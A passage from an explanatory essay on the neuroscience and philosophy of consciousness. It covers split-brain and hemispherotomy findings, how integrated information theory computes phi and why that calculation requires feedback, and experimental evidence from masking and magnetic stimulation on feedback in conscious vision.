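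Volz and colleagues think that two agents could produce the same results. Either hemisphere can control either arm well enough for simple pointing, so the hemisphere that saw the dot may have moved both hands. Their example is a patient, JW, who saw "hot" on one side and "dog" on the other. His left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it. He did not combine the words to draw a hot dog, which suggests that each hemisphere controlled the hand in turn.

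This doesn't explain correct spoken answers about things on the left. For those, Volz and colleagues suggest cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere produces a signal that the other can pick up, such as a tiny movement of the eyes or face. In a 1971 experiment, a patient called LB could name digits from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left, but took longer for larger digits. He said he counted silently until one number "stood out". The experimenters couldn't tell whether the signal travelled through his muscles or through deeper parts of his brain. Volz and colleagues criticize the 2017 paper for not giving response times for the spoken answers, which could have revealed a similar delay.

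Pinto's group replies that cross-cueing can carry only about one bit of information, enough to distinguish two possibilities, and that most of their tasks required more. LB's performance makes this hard to accept as a general limit, since choosing among eight digits takes three bits. But LB needed extra time, whereas Pinto's group found no significant difference in speed between the same-side and crossed conditions for answers by hand. The two groups also disagree about what information crossed over. Volz and colleagues say that a patient could report where a crossed stimulus was but not what it was, while the 2017 paper reports above-chance recognition of identity with every kind of answer. This matters because a small cue could easily convey a location, but conveying which of many pictures had appeared would be much harder.

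### Confident and wrong

Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023) later tried to explain how someone could respond to both sides of the screen but fail to compare them. In *Visual integration across fixation*, they describe 144 trials in which they showed a patient called DDC two shapes for 0.12 seconds and asked whether the shapes were the same. When both were on one side, he did better than chance, and he was more accurate when he felt more confident. With one shape on each side, he did no better than chance. Yet he was highly confident on 52 per cent of these trials, compared with 21 per cent when both shapes were on one side, and he said the trials with a shape on each side were much easier.

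Pinto and colleagues suggest that the callosum normally joins the two halves of the visual field automatically and unconsciously. They think DDC has lost this process without noticing, so he still relies on it for answers it can no longer supply. They predicted that he would do better if he had to combine the information deliberately. In a second experiment, he saw a square or a circle and then, after a delay, either a question mark, which meant he should name the shape, or an X, which meant he should answer "X". When the two items were on opposite sides, he was right 80.8 per cent of the time.

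That figure makes the effect look larger than it is. On the X trials he didn't need the shape. On the question-mark trials, of which there were at most 48, he scored 68.7 per cent across sides, and someone who saw only the question mark could get 50 per cent by guessing between square and circle. DDC probably did combine some information, but the result is weak evidence that one stream of experience contained both items, because a signal between two streams could also have let him answer. The first experiment also raises a problem for the 2017 study. If DDC can be highly confident while guessing, a patient's high confidence may not show that he consciously perceived what he was asked about.

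### When one centimetre is enough

Results from a new group of patients are closer to the classic ones. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) compared three people who had lost the whole callosum with a man, BT, who had kept about one centimetre of its rear end, the splenium. Researchers have usually linked the splenium to vision, so they expected BT to pass the visual tests and fail the others, but he passed them all. The table gives scores on tasks that required information to move between hemispheres.

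| Task | BT, about 1 cm spared | NR, full cut | TJ, full cut | LJ, full cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers are visible on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | not tested |
| Show on one hand where the other was touched | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Name an unseen object in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

TJ got only one attempt at naming an object with her left hand because she insisted that she felt nothing there. Yet the hand was not numb, since she made no errors in 26 trials when she could answer with the hand the experimenter had touched.

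Brain imaging of the same group showed a similar contrast. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (Santander, Bekir and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely activity in the two hemispheres rose and fell together. Patients with spared fibres kept widespread correlations between the hemispheres, while those with complete cuts lost most of them. In an abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, the researchers have since described a follow-up in which eight patients, two with partial and six with complete cuts, were scanned at rest and then while watching a film for 15 minutes. The film is a useful check because two hemispheres that receive the same input could become active together without exchanging signals. According to the abstract, some sensory and motor networks in the earlier scans still seemed integrated after a complete cut,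 although the patients' behaviour was divided.

All four of Bekir's patients had intact connections below the cortex, so those connections alone don't seem to be enough for normal performance. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because BT first took the tests 70 months after his operation and the others took them after 6 to 34 months, so his brain had at least twice as long to reorganise. Some tasks also had very few trials. In the object-naming task, BT got four out of five right and NR got three, and Bekir and colleagues count only BT's score as better than chance.

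The time since surgery may also help to explain the conflict with Pinto's results. Jarrett (2017) observed in *Looks like we’re going to have to re-write the textbooks* that Pinto's patients had their operations many years before the tests, so a real division might have faded.

If BT's result holds up in other patients, behaviour doesn't become less unified in proportion to the number of fibres cut. A small remaining path can carry enough information, perhaps after years of reorganisation. But Bekir and colleagues define "functional unity" as the absence of these performance failures, so their study concerns access unity. Whether a full cut also divides experience depends on how we interpret the failures.

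### One stream, two or something in between

Volz and colleagues think the patients have two streams of consciousness, one in each hemisphere, which cooperate through cues and deeper connections. If so, the hemispheres should sometimes work independently, and they do. In a 1994 experiment, patients searched for a visual target about twice as fast when the display was divided between the two sides as when it was all on one side. People with an intact callosum were no faster with the divided display. But the search may have been unconscious. Healthy brains also run many unconscious processes in parallel, and nobody concludes from this that they contain several streams.

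The patient may instead have one stream but be unable to use every part of it for every task. She would then experience "key" and "ring" together, but only her left hand could use "key" and only her speech could use "ring". Bayne and Chalmers suggested something like this by analogy with Sperling's experiment, in which people seemed to see more letters than they could report. Bayne later found two problems with the analogy. Sperling's subjects said they had seen more than they could report, but split-brain patients don't say this. A limit on how much can be reported also wouldn't explain why the patient says "ring" and not "key", because "key" is no harder to say.

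Still, a split between speech and action doesn't always mean a split in experience. Bayne mentions three-year-olds who sort cards by colour and are then told to sort them by animal. They can often state the new rule while they keep following the old one. We don't normally suppose that such a child has two streams of experience, one for knowing the new rule and another for sorting the cards.

Bayne nevertheless thinks the case for disunity is strong if the patient experiences both words at once. If her experiences of "key" and "ring" were unified, she should have an experience of "key" and "ring" together, and she gives no sign of one. He therefore questions whether she experiences both words at the same time. On his switch model, consciousness moves between the hemispheres, so she experiences one word and then the other, always within a single unified stream. If the model is right, the two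 hemispheres never support separate conscious states at the same moment. The fast visual search is hard for the model to explain, unless one side of the search was unconscious or consciousness switched fast enough to keep up with the search.

Partial unity, which seems at least logically possible, would put the patient between having one stream of experience and having two. Her experiences of "key" and "ring" might each be unified with the same mood or bodily feeling, but not with each other. This fits the surgery fairly well, since the deeper connections survive and might support shared experiences. But two separate streams with exactly similar moods would lead to the same behaviour as two overlapping streams that shared one mood, so an experimenter could not tell them apart by asking either hemisphere how it felt.

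Behavioural evidence is generally ambiguous between one stream of experience and two. A patient's conflicting answers may come from two streams or from one stream with divided access, and consistent answers may come from one stream or from two that share information. In one demonstration, Joe, a split-brain patient, saw a digit on his left and guessed aloud until he got it right. As he guessed, his left hand pointed up or down to show whether to go higher or lower. De Haan and colleagues note that he may have known the digit and had trouble finding the word, although the exchange looks like a conversation between two people.

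They propose a test that avoids visible responses. A patient would choose freely among four options and indicate the choice by imagining something, while researchers used a scanner to try to read the choice from each hemisphere separately. Two independent choosers picking at random should agree only about a quarter of the time. Frequent disagreement would be hard to reconcile with a single agent. But agreement might only mean that one hemisphere had influenced the other. Even clear disagreement would show only that there were two decisions, and we would still have to argue that there were two experiences.

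The answer matters for theories of consciousness because they make different predictions. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when a central network broadcasts it to many parts of the brain. Each hemisphere has its own frontal hub for such a network, so the theory seems to imply two streams of consciousness. De Haan and colleagues think integrated information theory also implies two, because each hemisphere is much more integrated internally than with the other.

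Lamme's recurrent processing theory, by contrast, allows one mind to contain conscious perceptions that are not integrated with one another. Its defenders point to healthy people who follow several moving objects on both sides of a screen. Each hemisphere tracks the objects on its own side independently, yet the person seems to see them all. If this is right, feedback may make each perception conscious without unifying them. Something other than feedback would then have to explain why perceptions in two poorly connected hemispheres belong to the same stream.

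### Cortex with no way in or out

In a more drastic operation, hemispherotomy, surgeons disconnect a child's diseased hemisphere, or a large part of it, from the other hemisphere and from the structures below the cortex. They leave the tissue in the skull with its blood supply. The child recovers and lives with the other hemisphere, which is clearly enough for consciousness. The isolated cortex receives nothing from the senses, except sometimes smell, and controls no muscles, so no one could learn from the child's behaviour about any experiences it might have.

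Areas within the isolated cortex can still act on one another. In *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020) scanned two children and found organised networks in the disconnected hemisphere. A computer classifier grouped the pattern of these networks with those of minimally conscious patients. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) report in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* that the hemisphere also keeps activity in the default-mode network, areas associated with daydreaming and thinking about oneself. Some researchers have wondered whether such a hemisphere might be an "island of awareness", perhaps having something like dreams. But these networks can also persist in coma, under general anaesthesia and in deep sleep, so finding them doesn't show that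 anyone is having an experience.

*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) compares recordings of electrical brain activity from ten awake children before surgery and at least six months after it. The surgery isolated a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and a large rear portion of one in the other three. Afterward, slow waves of less than two cycles per second dominated the isolated cortex. In all ten children, the power of the signal from the isolated cortex also fell more steeply from low to high frequencies than it had before surgery. This steepness changes with the level of consciousness. Compared with recordings from 44 healthy children, activity in the isolated cortex resembled deep sleep, while activity in the opposite hemisphere resembled wakefulness.

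The opposite hemisphere had also lost its connections across the callosum, but it kept its input from below the cortex. The isolated hemisphere's loss of this input is therefore the more likely cause of its slow waves. This loss also makes it a poor model of a split brain, in which both hemispheres keep such input and can take part in waking life.

Colombo and colleagues conclude, provisionally, that experience in the isolated cortex is absent or reduced. In one large survey, people woken from the deepest stage of sleep reported no experience only about 70 per cent of the time. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, can be awake and conscious despite prominent slow waves. The activity in the isolated cortex also differed somewhat from normal sleep. The waves were smaller and longer than in sleeping children, and the brief bursts called sleep spindles were missing, as expected,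 because they depend on the thalamus, a structure below the cortex that surgeons had disconnected.

Recordings from inside the brain show that during the slow waves, neurons repeatedly fall silent for a moment, which interrupts the exchange of signals between areas. The isolated cortex may therefore have the right feedback loops but be unable to sustain complex activity in them. If it has no experience, then having feedback connections, even across a whole human hemisphere, is not sufficient for experience. Someone who thinks feedback is sufficient could reply that only sustained feedback counts. But if the isolated cortex does have experience, a single skull can hold two streams of experience with almost no connection between them, and the child who speaks to us would know about only one.

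## How does integrated information theory get from unity to feedback?

Surgery can show that abilities depend on certain connections in the brain, but it doesn't explain why experience should depend on connections at all. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his colleagues have been revising for two decades, offers an answer that starts from unity. Every experience is a whole, not a collection of separate experiences. The physical system underlying it must therefore also be a whole, in the sense that its power to cause things is more than the powers of its separate parts. Dividing such a system in two would change that power, even if only the connections in one direction were cut. The parts of a system that meets this condition all act on one another, so the system contains feedback.

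The last step is mathematical and sound. The argument is more open to objection where it infers the unity of a physical system from the unity of an experience, and where it assumes that one-way cuts are the right test.

### Axioms and postulates

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* begins with the fact that experience exists, which nobody can doubt without having an experience of doubt. It then lists five axioms, properties that are supposed to be true of every conceivable experience. Integration means that an experience is a whole, irreducible to separate experiences. Intrinsicality means that it exists for the subject who has it. Information means that it is specific, so Mary at her red light is having this particular experience. Exclusion means that it has definite borders, so Mary's includes the protesters in front of her but not the street behind her. Composition means that it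 has a structure, made up of things like the lamp and the song and the relations between them. The list leaves out space, the flow of time and the sense of self because, according to the theory, we can conceive of experiences without them.

These axioms are only about experience. To apply them to brains, the theory needs an account of physical existence, and it uses a causal one. Something exists physically if it can "take and make a difference", meaning that other things can affect it and it can affect other things. This ability is called cause–effect power. Each axiom then becomes a postulate, a requirement on the cause–effect power of the substrate of consciousness. The substrate is a set of units, such as neurons, that an experimenter could in principle observe and manipulate.

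According to the integration postulate, the units must specify their causes and effects as one set, in a way that doesn't reduce to what separate subsets do. The other postulates also require the units to have power over themselves (intrinsicality), pick out a particular past state and a particular future state (information), and form a definite set (exclusion). Subsets of the units must also have causes and effects of their own, which overlap to form a structure (composition).

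### Measuring what a cut destroys

The calculation starts from a table called a transition probability matrix. For every state a system could be in, the table gives the probability of each state it could be in one step later. Two units that can each be on or off have four joint states, so their table has four rows and four columns. To fill it in, an experimenter would have to put the system into each state and see what follows, because the system might never enter some states on its own. Units outside the system count as background conditions.

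The next step is to find the effect that the system specifies in its current state. Each possible next state has a probability p given the current state, and an average probability over all the states the system might have been in. The effect state is the one with the largest value of p × log₂(p / average).

Then comes the cut. A directional partition divides the units into two or more parts and severs the inputs of each part, its outputs, or both. Severing a connection means replacing its signal with noise, so that the receiving unit gets "on" or "off" with equal probability, whatever the sending unit is doing. If q is the probability of the effect state after the cut, the loss is

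φₑ = p × log₂(p / q)

When the cut makes no difference, q equals p and the loss is zero. A similar formula gives the loss for causes, φ꜀, and the smaller of the two losses counts as the loss for that cut.

A system can be cut in many ways, so the calculation finds the minimum partition, the cut with the smallest loss relative to the largest loss that a cut of that form could produce. *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) proved that this largest possible loss equals the number of possible connections the cut severs. The actual loss across the minimum partition is the system's integrated information, φₛ or "small phi". One then repeats the procedure for every overlapping set of units. The set with the highest φₛ is a complex and, according to the theory, a substrate of consciousness.

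### Two units that copy each other

A simplified example shows how this works. It considers only effects and leaves out the comparison between different kinds of cut.

Two units, A and B, each copy the other's previous state. If both are on, a state we can write as 11, the next state will be 11 with probability 1. If we replace A's signal to B with noise, A will still be on at the next step because it copies B, but B will be on only half the time. The probability of 11 falls from 1 to ½, and the loss is 1 × log₂(1 / ½), or one bit. Replacing B's signal to A with noise also loses one bit, so the units can't be separated in either direction without a loss.

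Now suppose that each unit copies itself instead. From state 11 the next state is again 11 with probability 1, but noise between the units doesn't change that probability. No signal passes between them, so they are two separate systems that happen to be on at the same time.

In *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy*, Tanabe (2026) gives a three-unit version of this contrast. In one network the units form a ring, each copying the one before it. In the other, two units copy each other and the third copies itself. Every unit copies correctly 75 per cent of the time. When all three units are on, the two networks have the same probability of moving to each possible next state, yet φₛ is about 0.49 for the ring and zero for the other network. Someone who knew only these probabilities could not tell which network was a whole, because unity in IIT depends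 on what would happen if the connections were interfered with.

### Why a chain scores zero

In a chain, A copies an input from outside and B copies A. Suppose the input, A and B are all on. The next state of A and B is then 11 with probability 1. Putting noise on the connection from A to B loses one bit, as before. But cutting in the other direction, from B to A, loses nothing, because B never sends a signal to A. The minimum loss is zero, so A and B do not form a whole.

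The same reasoning applies to any feedforward system. Its units can be arranged in a line so that every connection runs from left to right. Dividing the line at any point and replacing the right-to-left signals with noise changes nothing, because there are no such signals, so φₛ is zero. A system of several units can have a φₛ above zero only if it is strongly connected, which means that a signal can get from any unit to any other, either directly or through other units.

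In IIT, feedback is necessary for a set of units to be a whole, but it is not sufficient. The earlier network, in which A feeds B, and B and C feed each other, contains a loop, but nothing in the network acts on A, so the three units together score zero. Only B and C could form a whole, and they don't in every state. B switches on if either A or C was on one step earlier. While A is on, B will come on whatever C does. The connection from C to B is still there, but it has no causal effect in that state, so adding noise to it makes no difference and φₛ for the pair is zero.

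A system that scores zero as a whole may still contain smaller complexes. One of the three coin-counting networks in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* has a unit that acts on two others, which do not act back on it. The network scores zero and breaks up into three complexes of one unit each. A single unit can be a complex because it has no parts to separate, but it scores above zero only if its present state affects its next state, which is a small feedback loop. In a strictly feedforward system, no unit affects itself, even indirectly, so there are no complexes of any size.

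### Where the demand for feedback comes from

The chain scores zero only because the cuts are one-way. If we had to cut both directions at once, every cut between A and B would remove the connection from A to B and lose one bit. The chain would then count as a whole, though it has no feedback. The unity axiom therefore doesn't lead to feedback unless the argument also gives a reason for using one-way cuts.

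Marshall and colleagues consider a part of a system that receives signals from the rest but sends none back. A two-way cut would change what happens to that part, so the system would seem unified. But the part does not affect the state of anything else in the system, and they conclude that the system does not specify its state as a whole. The IIT 4.0 paper likewise requires each part to affect the rest and be affected by it.

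This reasoning depends on the word "and" in the theory's criterion for existence, which requires a thing to take *and* make a difference. The theory's proponents point out that a similar principle in Plato's *Sophist* uses "or" instead, so that a thing is real if it can either affect something else or be affected by something else. Under Plato's version, the last unit in a chain would count as real because other units in the chain affect it, and the case for one-way cuts would be much weaker.

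Nothing in Mary's experience seems to favour "and" over "or". She experiences the light and the song together, but she doesn't experience the seeing and the hearing as acting on each other. The demand for two-way influence comes from a view about what it takes for something to exist physically. That view may be right, but it isn't self-evident in the way the axioms are meant to be, and someone could reject it while accepting that every experience is unified.

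### What the full measure adds

The copying pair scored one bit in the simplified example, but it scores two under the full IIT 4.0 measure. Cutting one direction severs one possible connection and loses one bit, while cutting both severs two and loses two bits. Both cuts therefore lose one bit per possible connection severed and tie for minimum partition, so a further rule selects the cut with the larger total loss. The unit is called the ibit, or intrinsic bit, because the formula multiplies ordinary bits by a probability.

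According to integrated information theory, a system has an experience only if it is more causally irreducible than anything that overlaps with it. Being irreducible isn't enough, because many overlapping sets of units can be irreducible to some degree. In one six-unit network from the IIT 4.0 paper, the whole network has a φₛ of 0.15, but four of its units have a φₛ of 0.27 on their own. Only the four form a complex, so on this theory the six would not have an experience as a group. The theory's proponents suspect that human brains are similar. The whole brain is clearly integrated, but a set of regions mostly towards the back of the cortex may be more so.

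This rule lets IIT explain why Mary doesn't share a stream of experience with her passenger, a question that the definition of a subject left open. Two people in conversation act on each other, so they are strongly connected. But the connections within each brain are presumably far stronger than those between the two brains, so each brain, or some part of it, would score higher than the pair. The same reasoning applies to William James's twelve men with their twelve words.

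Small phi (φₛ) determines which units form a complex. A separate quantity, Φ or "big phi", measures how much experience there is. It is the sum of the integrated information of all the causes and effects that subsets of the complex specify and of the relations among them. A ring of six units, each copying the one before with a little noise, has a φₛ of 1.74 ibits and a Φ of 7.65. Another six-unit network, with many different connections between its units, has a Φ of 11,452. A set of units needs feedback to qualify as one thing, but how much experience it has depends mainly on how much its parts overlap in what they affect.

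### The same axioms with a different formula

The definition of φₛ has recently changed. In *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025) consider a single unit that copies its own state perfectly and is now on. An experimenter could switch it off and learn that it would then stay off. But left to itself, the unit has no alternative to staying on, so they conclude that it cannot make a difference to itself.

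The revised theory requires a system to have a range of alternative states as well as to favour one of them. The measure of this range, called intrinsic differentiation, is −log₂ p, where p is the probability of the system's next state. It is zero when the next state is certain and grows as that state becomes less probable. The older quantity, which measures how strongly a system favours one state over chance, is now called intrinsic specification. A system's φₛ can be no higher than the lowest of its differentiation, its specification and its loss across the minimum partition, so if any of these is zero, φₛ is zero.

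Tanabe derives a formula for the new φₛ of two units that copy each other and are both on. If each unit copies correctly with probability r, the new φₛ is the smaller of 2r² log₂(2r) and −2 log₂ r. The first expression is the score under the 2023 definition. The table gives both scores for several values of r.

| Chance of copying correctly | φₛ, 2023 definition (ibits) | φₛ, new definition (ibits) |
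|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.658 | 0.658 |
| 90% | 1.374 | 0.304 |
| 99% | 1.932 | 0.029 |
| 100% | 2 | 0 |

More reliable copying always gave a higher score under the 2023 definition, but under the new one the score peaks at about 0.75 ibits, when each unit copies correctly 77 per cent of the time, and falls to zero for perfect copying. Larger rings score slightly higher if their reliability is well chosen, but Tanabe proves that no finite ring with all its units on reaches one ibit.

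The revision also affects published examples. The three coin-counting networks are deterministic, so they now score zero at the level of their individual units, including the two that had scored 2 ibits. Another example has two units that each act roughly as an AND gate, and the pair can also be described as a single larger unit that is on when both are on. In earlier work with the noise set at 5 per cent, the larger unit scored higher. With the new formula, it scores higher only when the noise is above 9.6 per cent, so in the original example the two small units now have the higher score. According to IIT, this changes what exists to have an experience. Other results are more stable. For instance, a six-unit network from the 2023 paper is still a complex at its original noise setting.

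The preprint of *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* (Mayner, Marshall and Tononi, 2026) described differentiation as essentially a measure of indeterminism. This came close to saying that experience requires randomness, which would be surprising. The published version adds a paragraph to distinguish differentiation from randomness. Alternatives can come from random behaviour, but they can also come from a coarse description. If many arrangements of molecules correspond to the same state of a neuron, that state may leave the neuron's next state open, even when the molecules behave almost deterministically. A nearly deterministic brain can therefore score above zero, provided that the right units are large enough.

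The argument about feedback is unchanged, since the cuts work as before and a feedforward system still scores zero. But a perfect feedback loop no longer counts as a complex, even though the axioms stayed the same. So the axioms leave a lot of room in the choice of a measure. A proof narrows that choice by showing that only one way of comparing two probability distributions meets three conditions based on the postulates. It doesn't settle which distributions to compare, how to weigh large cuts against small ones, or whether to take the lowest of several quantities instead of, say, their average.

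The measure also assumes that a system consists of a finite number of units, each with a finite number of states, which change in discrete steps. Brains don't come divided up like this, so someone has to choose the units and the length of a step before calculating φₛ. The theory's rule is to choose the units and step length that give the highest φₛ, but the AND-gate example shows that the answer can depend on the version of the formula.

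### Must the physical basis share the unity of experience?

Even with an agreed measure, it isn't obvious that a unified experience needs a correspondingly unified physical basis. What a state presents need not resemble the thing that carries it. The sentence "the light is red" isn't red, and a printed photograph of a smooth wall consists of separate dots. Similarly, Mary's experience of the light and the song together might depend on processes that are not a causal whole.

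Proponents of IIT would reject these comparisons because they think an experience is identical to the brain's causal structure, rather than carried or described by it, and identical things must share their properties. This reply works if the identity is true. But the postulates are supposed to tell us which structure an experience might be identical to, so using the identity to justify the postulates would be circular.

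The identity would also leave open which physical relation corresponds to experienced unity. A feedforward network could have a unit that comes on only when the traffic light is red and the radio is playing *Goodnight Irene*. No part of the network that received only the sights or only the sounds could do the same job. In that sense the network joins the two, though its φₛ is zero. A defender of IIT can answer that the network has a unit that depends on both inputs but isn't itself one thing. But the integration postulate was meant to establish whether that matters for experience.

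The IIT 4.0 paper argues that its postulates are necessary for consciousness because we cannot conceive of an experience that lacks the corresponding properties. But even if we cannot conceive of an experience that isn't a whole, we may still be able to conceive of one that is a whole and depends on a causally reducible system. People who find the axiom undeniable often have no trouble conceiving of a conscious feedforward machine. Such a machine may be impossible, but the axiom alone doesn't show that it is.

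The axiom is hardest to doubt when it means only that each single experience is unified. A physical version could require just as little, by counting whatever processes underlie one experience as one substrate, however they are connected. To require two-way causal influence, we have to add an assumption about how brains produce experience, and that assumption isn't certain just because the axiom is.

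### An inference to a good explanation

IIT's proponents don't claim to deduce the postulates from the axioms. They call the step an "inference to a good explanation". On this view, we know that experience is unified, that fact needs a physical explanation, and a causally irreducible substrate is a good one. The proponents' wiki page *axioms and postulates* similarly says that the essential properties of experience "must have an explanation", and that the postulates are an attempt to give it in physical terms. *Integrated information theory*, an older article in the online encyclopedia Scholarpedia, gives a similarly practical reason for defining existence causally. If nothing could ever affect a thing, we would have no reason to suppose that it was there.

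The latest papers keep this position, though they state it in strong terms. In both the preprint and the published version, Mayner and colleagues describe the theory as "postulating" that the properties of experience must be reflected in properties of the physical substrate. The preprint's abstract calls the balance between differentiation and specification necessary for intrinsic existence, "i.e., for consciousness". The 2026 abstract says the balance is necessary for intrinsic existence and therefore, "according to IIT", for consciousness. This small change makes it clearer that the conclusion depends on accepting the theory.

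This reply deals with the complaint that the postulates don't follow logically from the axioms, since explanations in science rarely follow logically from what they explain. But if we accept it, we can no longer claim that the postulates are as certain as the axioms, and we have to judge them as we would other hypotheses. The IIT 4.0 paper lists suitable standards, including how many facts an explanation covers, how precise and simple it is, and whether it makes testable predictions.

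By those standards the theory has some successes. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has several times as many neurons as the cerebral cortex but seems to contribute nothing to consciousness. IIT explains this by the cerebellum's wiring: it has many modules with little connection between them, so cuts between modules make almost no difference. The theory also offers an explanation of why consciousness fades in early deep sleep, even though the cortex's wiring is still intact. Slow waves stop signals between areas from having reliable effects, and the same would apply to a surgically isolated hemisphere.

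Still, these successes are stronger evidence that causal integration matters in general than they are for φₛ. Nobody can calculate φₛ for a brain with present methods, because the calculation compares distinct patterns of cut connections, and their number grows rapidly with the number of units. Two units have only 3 patterns, but Tanabe counted 22 for three units, 1,061 for five and 510,313 for eight. A full analysis has to make such comparisons for every candidate set of units. Researchers therefore test the theory with much rougher estimates of how well brain areas affect one another, and many different measures of integration would predict the same results. The facts about the cerebellum and sleep also don't show that integration matters *because* experience is unified. A theory with no axiom about unity could explain them equally well if it made two-way signalling important for some other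 reason.

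## What do brain experiments show about feedback and conscious perception?

Recurrent processing theory holds that experience requires two-way signalling, but it does not rely on an axiom about unity. Victor Lamme based the theory on the order in which signals pass through the visual cortex. It predicts that if researchers blocked the signals returning to lower visual areas without affecting the outgoing signals, a person would stop seeing a picture even though the brain had registered it. Researchers have tried to do this by showing other pictures, applying magnetic pulses and giving drugs. Their results are fairly good evidence that ordinary human vision needs feedback, but much weaker evidence that feedback is enough for experience.

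### From the forward sweep to widespread feedback

When a picture appears, the signal takes roughly 60 milliseconds to get from the eye to the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the brain. It then moves up through areas that respond to features such as shape and motion, and on to the parietal and frontal cortex. *Measuring unconscious cognition* describes Lamme and Roelfsema's comparison of 48 studies of how quickly different areas respond. The first wave of activity reached most of the cortex, including areas that control movement, within about 150 milliseconds. At that speed, cells have only about 10 milliseconds to pass the signal on, so most must do so with their next spike and have almost no time to take in feedback. Lamme and Roelfsema called this wave the fast feedforward sweep.

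Closer To Truth's *Lamme's Recurrent Processing Theory* describes Lamme's four stages of visual processing. First, visual areas process the incoming signal locally. The signal then travels up the hierarchy, still in one direction, far enough to influence action. Next, higher visual areas send signals back to lower ones, creating local feedback. Finally, feedback spreads to much of the brain.

Lamme holds that local feedback is necessary and sufficient for experience. Once the loops extend to the prefrontal cortex, the person can also report the stimulus and hold it in memory. *Conscious birds* calls the first state "seeing" and the second "knowing", which correspond roughly to Block's phenomenal and access consciousness.

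According to global neuronal workspace theory, local feedback isn't enough for conscious perception. Loops must also connect the sensory areas with the broadcasting network in the frontal and parietal cortex. This network amplifies the information, a process called ignition. Lamme complains that the theory is "all about access but not about seeing". A workspace theorist can reply that Lamme has postulated a kind of seeing that people can't report. Lamme's theory and workspace theory both involve feedback, so evidence that feedback matters doesn't favour either.

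Block qualifies Lamme's claim, arguing that local feedback loops are sufficient for experience only under certain background conditions, which probably include working connections to structures below the cortex. This would explain why a surgically isolated hemisphere might have loops but no experience. It also makes Lamme's claim of sufficiency much weaker.

### What a mask takes away

A picture that people would normally see can become invisible if a second picture, the mask, follows it closely. In one version, described by Doerig and colleagues, an arrow flashes before a larger arrow with a gap in the middle. People see only the larger arrow and press a button to show which way it points. They are faster when the hidden arrow points the same way. This effect, called priming, shows that the hidden arrow's signal travelled far enough through the brain to influence a hand movement.

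On Lamme's theory, the forward sweep causes the priming, and the mask prevents the feedback that would have made the first arrow visible. Fahrenfort, Scholte and Lamme looked for this missing feedback in *Masking disrupts reentrant processing in human visual cortex* (2007) by recording electrical activity from the scalp while people tried to detect figures that differed from the background only in texture.

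Tapia and Beck (2014), in *Probing feedforward and feedback contributions to awareness with visual masking*, summarise the timing. When people saw the figure, recorded brain activity differed between the figure and the background in three phases. The first lasted until about 110 milliseconds after the figure appeared and occurred over the visual areas at the back and sides of the head, as expected from the forward sweep. From 110 milliseconds, a difference at the very back of the head suggested that signals were returning to early visual areas. The third phase followed at 200 to 300 milliseconds. With a mask, only the first phase remained, and people detected the figure no better than chance.

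Recordings from V1 in monkeys are consistent with this. Masks suppress the firing that comes more than 100 milliseconds after the target and largely spare the earlier firing, and only the later firing correlates with signs that the animal saw the target. So late activity in V1 is a good candidate for a neural correlate of seeing. Masking can show that this activity is necessary only if the mask doesn't impair seeing in some other way. It might, because the mask is also a picture and triggers its own forward sweep. Fahrenfort and colleagues concluded only that masking works "at least partly" by disrupting feedback.

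Macknik and Martinez-Conde (2008), in *The role of feedback in visual masking and visual processing*, proposed a model of masking that needs no feedback. *Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing* argues that no such model can explain metacontrast, a type of masking in which the mask borders the target without covering it. People see the target well if the two appear together. The mask hides the target only if it comes later, by about 50 milliseconds in many experiments and about 100 in daylight viewing. The delay alone doesn't prove that the mask arrives just in time to catch returning feedback signals, because a fast response to the mask could also catch up with a slower response to the target on the way up the visual system.

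Another argument that feedback is unnecessary comes from masking. People can often identify an animal or a scene even when a mask appears well under 100 milliseconds later, which seems to leave no time for signals to return. Tapia and Beck answer that the masks in these experiments may have been weak. Faces are best masked by other faces, and scenes by other scenes, so a simple pattern may interfere very little with the processing of a photograph. A picture shown briefly can still trigger feedback after it disappears.

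### Interrupting the return signal

Transcranial magnetic stimulation avoids some of these problems because it doesn't involve a second picture. A coil held against the head produces a brief magnetic pulse that disturbs activity in the cortex beneath it. A pulse over the back of the head about 100 milliseconds after a picture appears often makes the picture hard to see. If the signal takes 60 milliseconds to reach V1, the pulse disturbs V1 about 40 milliseconds after the signal arrives, which is close to the delay at which a mask works best. The pulse can also undo masking. When it comes about 100 milliseconds after the mask, people have trouble seeing the mask, and the hidden target becomes much easier to see.

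The best-known test of feedback in particular is an experiment that Pascual-Leone and Walsh published in 2001 as *Fast backprojections from the motion to the primary visual area*. A pulse over V5, an area that responds to visual motion, can make people see moving flashes of light that aren't there. Pascual-Leone and Walsh followed this pulse with a weaker one over V1 and varied the delay. The second pulse reduced the experience of motion when it came 5 to 45 milliseconds after the first, most strongly at 25 milliseconds.

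Because the activity started in V5, the second pulse had no incoming signal from the eye to block, so it probably interfered with signals going from V5 back to V1. According to Jacobs and Sack (2012), in *Behavior in Oblivion*, a later study got the same result with real moving stimuli. This is better evidence than masking that the return signal is necessary, because the experimenters chose where and when to intervene. But it shows only that a return signal is necessary for experiences of motion in ordinary human brains, not that every kind of experience, or even every visual experience, needs one.

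Tapia and Beck mention a possible exception. Two patients who were blind in half of their visual field reported flashes there when researchers stimulated the parietal cortex. If the patients had no working V1 for that half, the flashes could hardly have depended on feedback to V1. Flashes from parietal stimulation are less vivid than those from stimulating the back of the head, and the two kinds may have different causes. Feedback loops between other areas might have been enough to produce the parietal flashes, so these cases are stronger evidence against a special role for V1 than against feedback in general.

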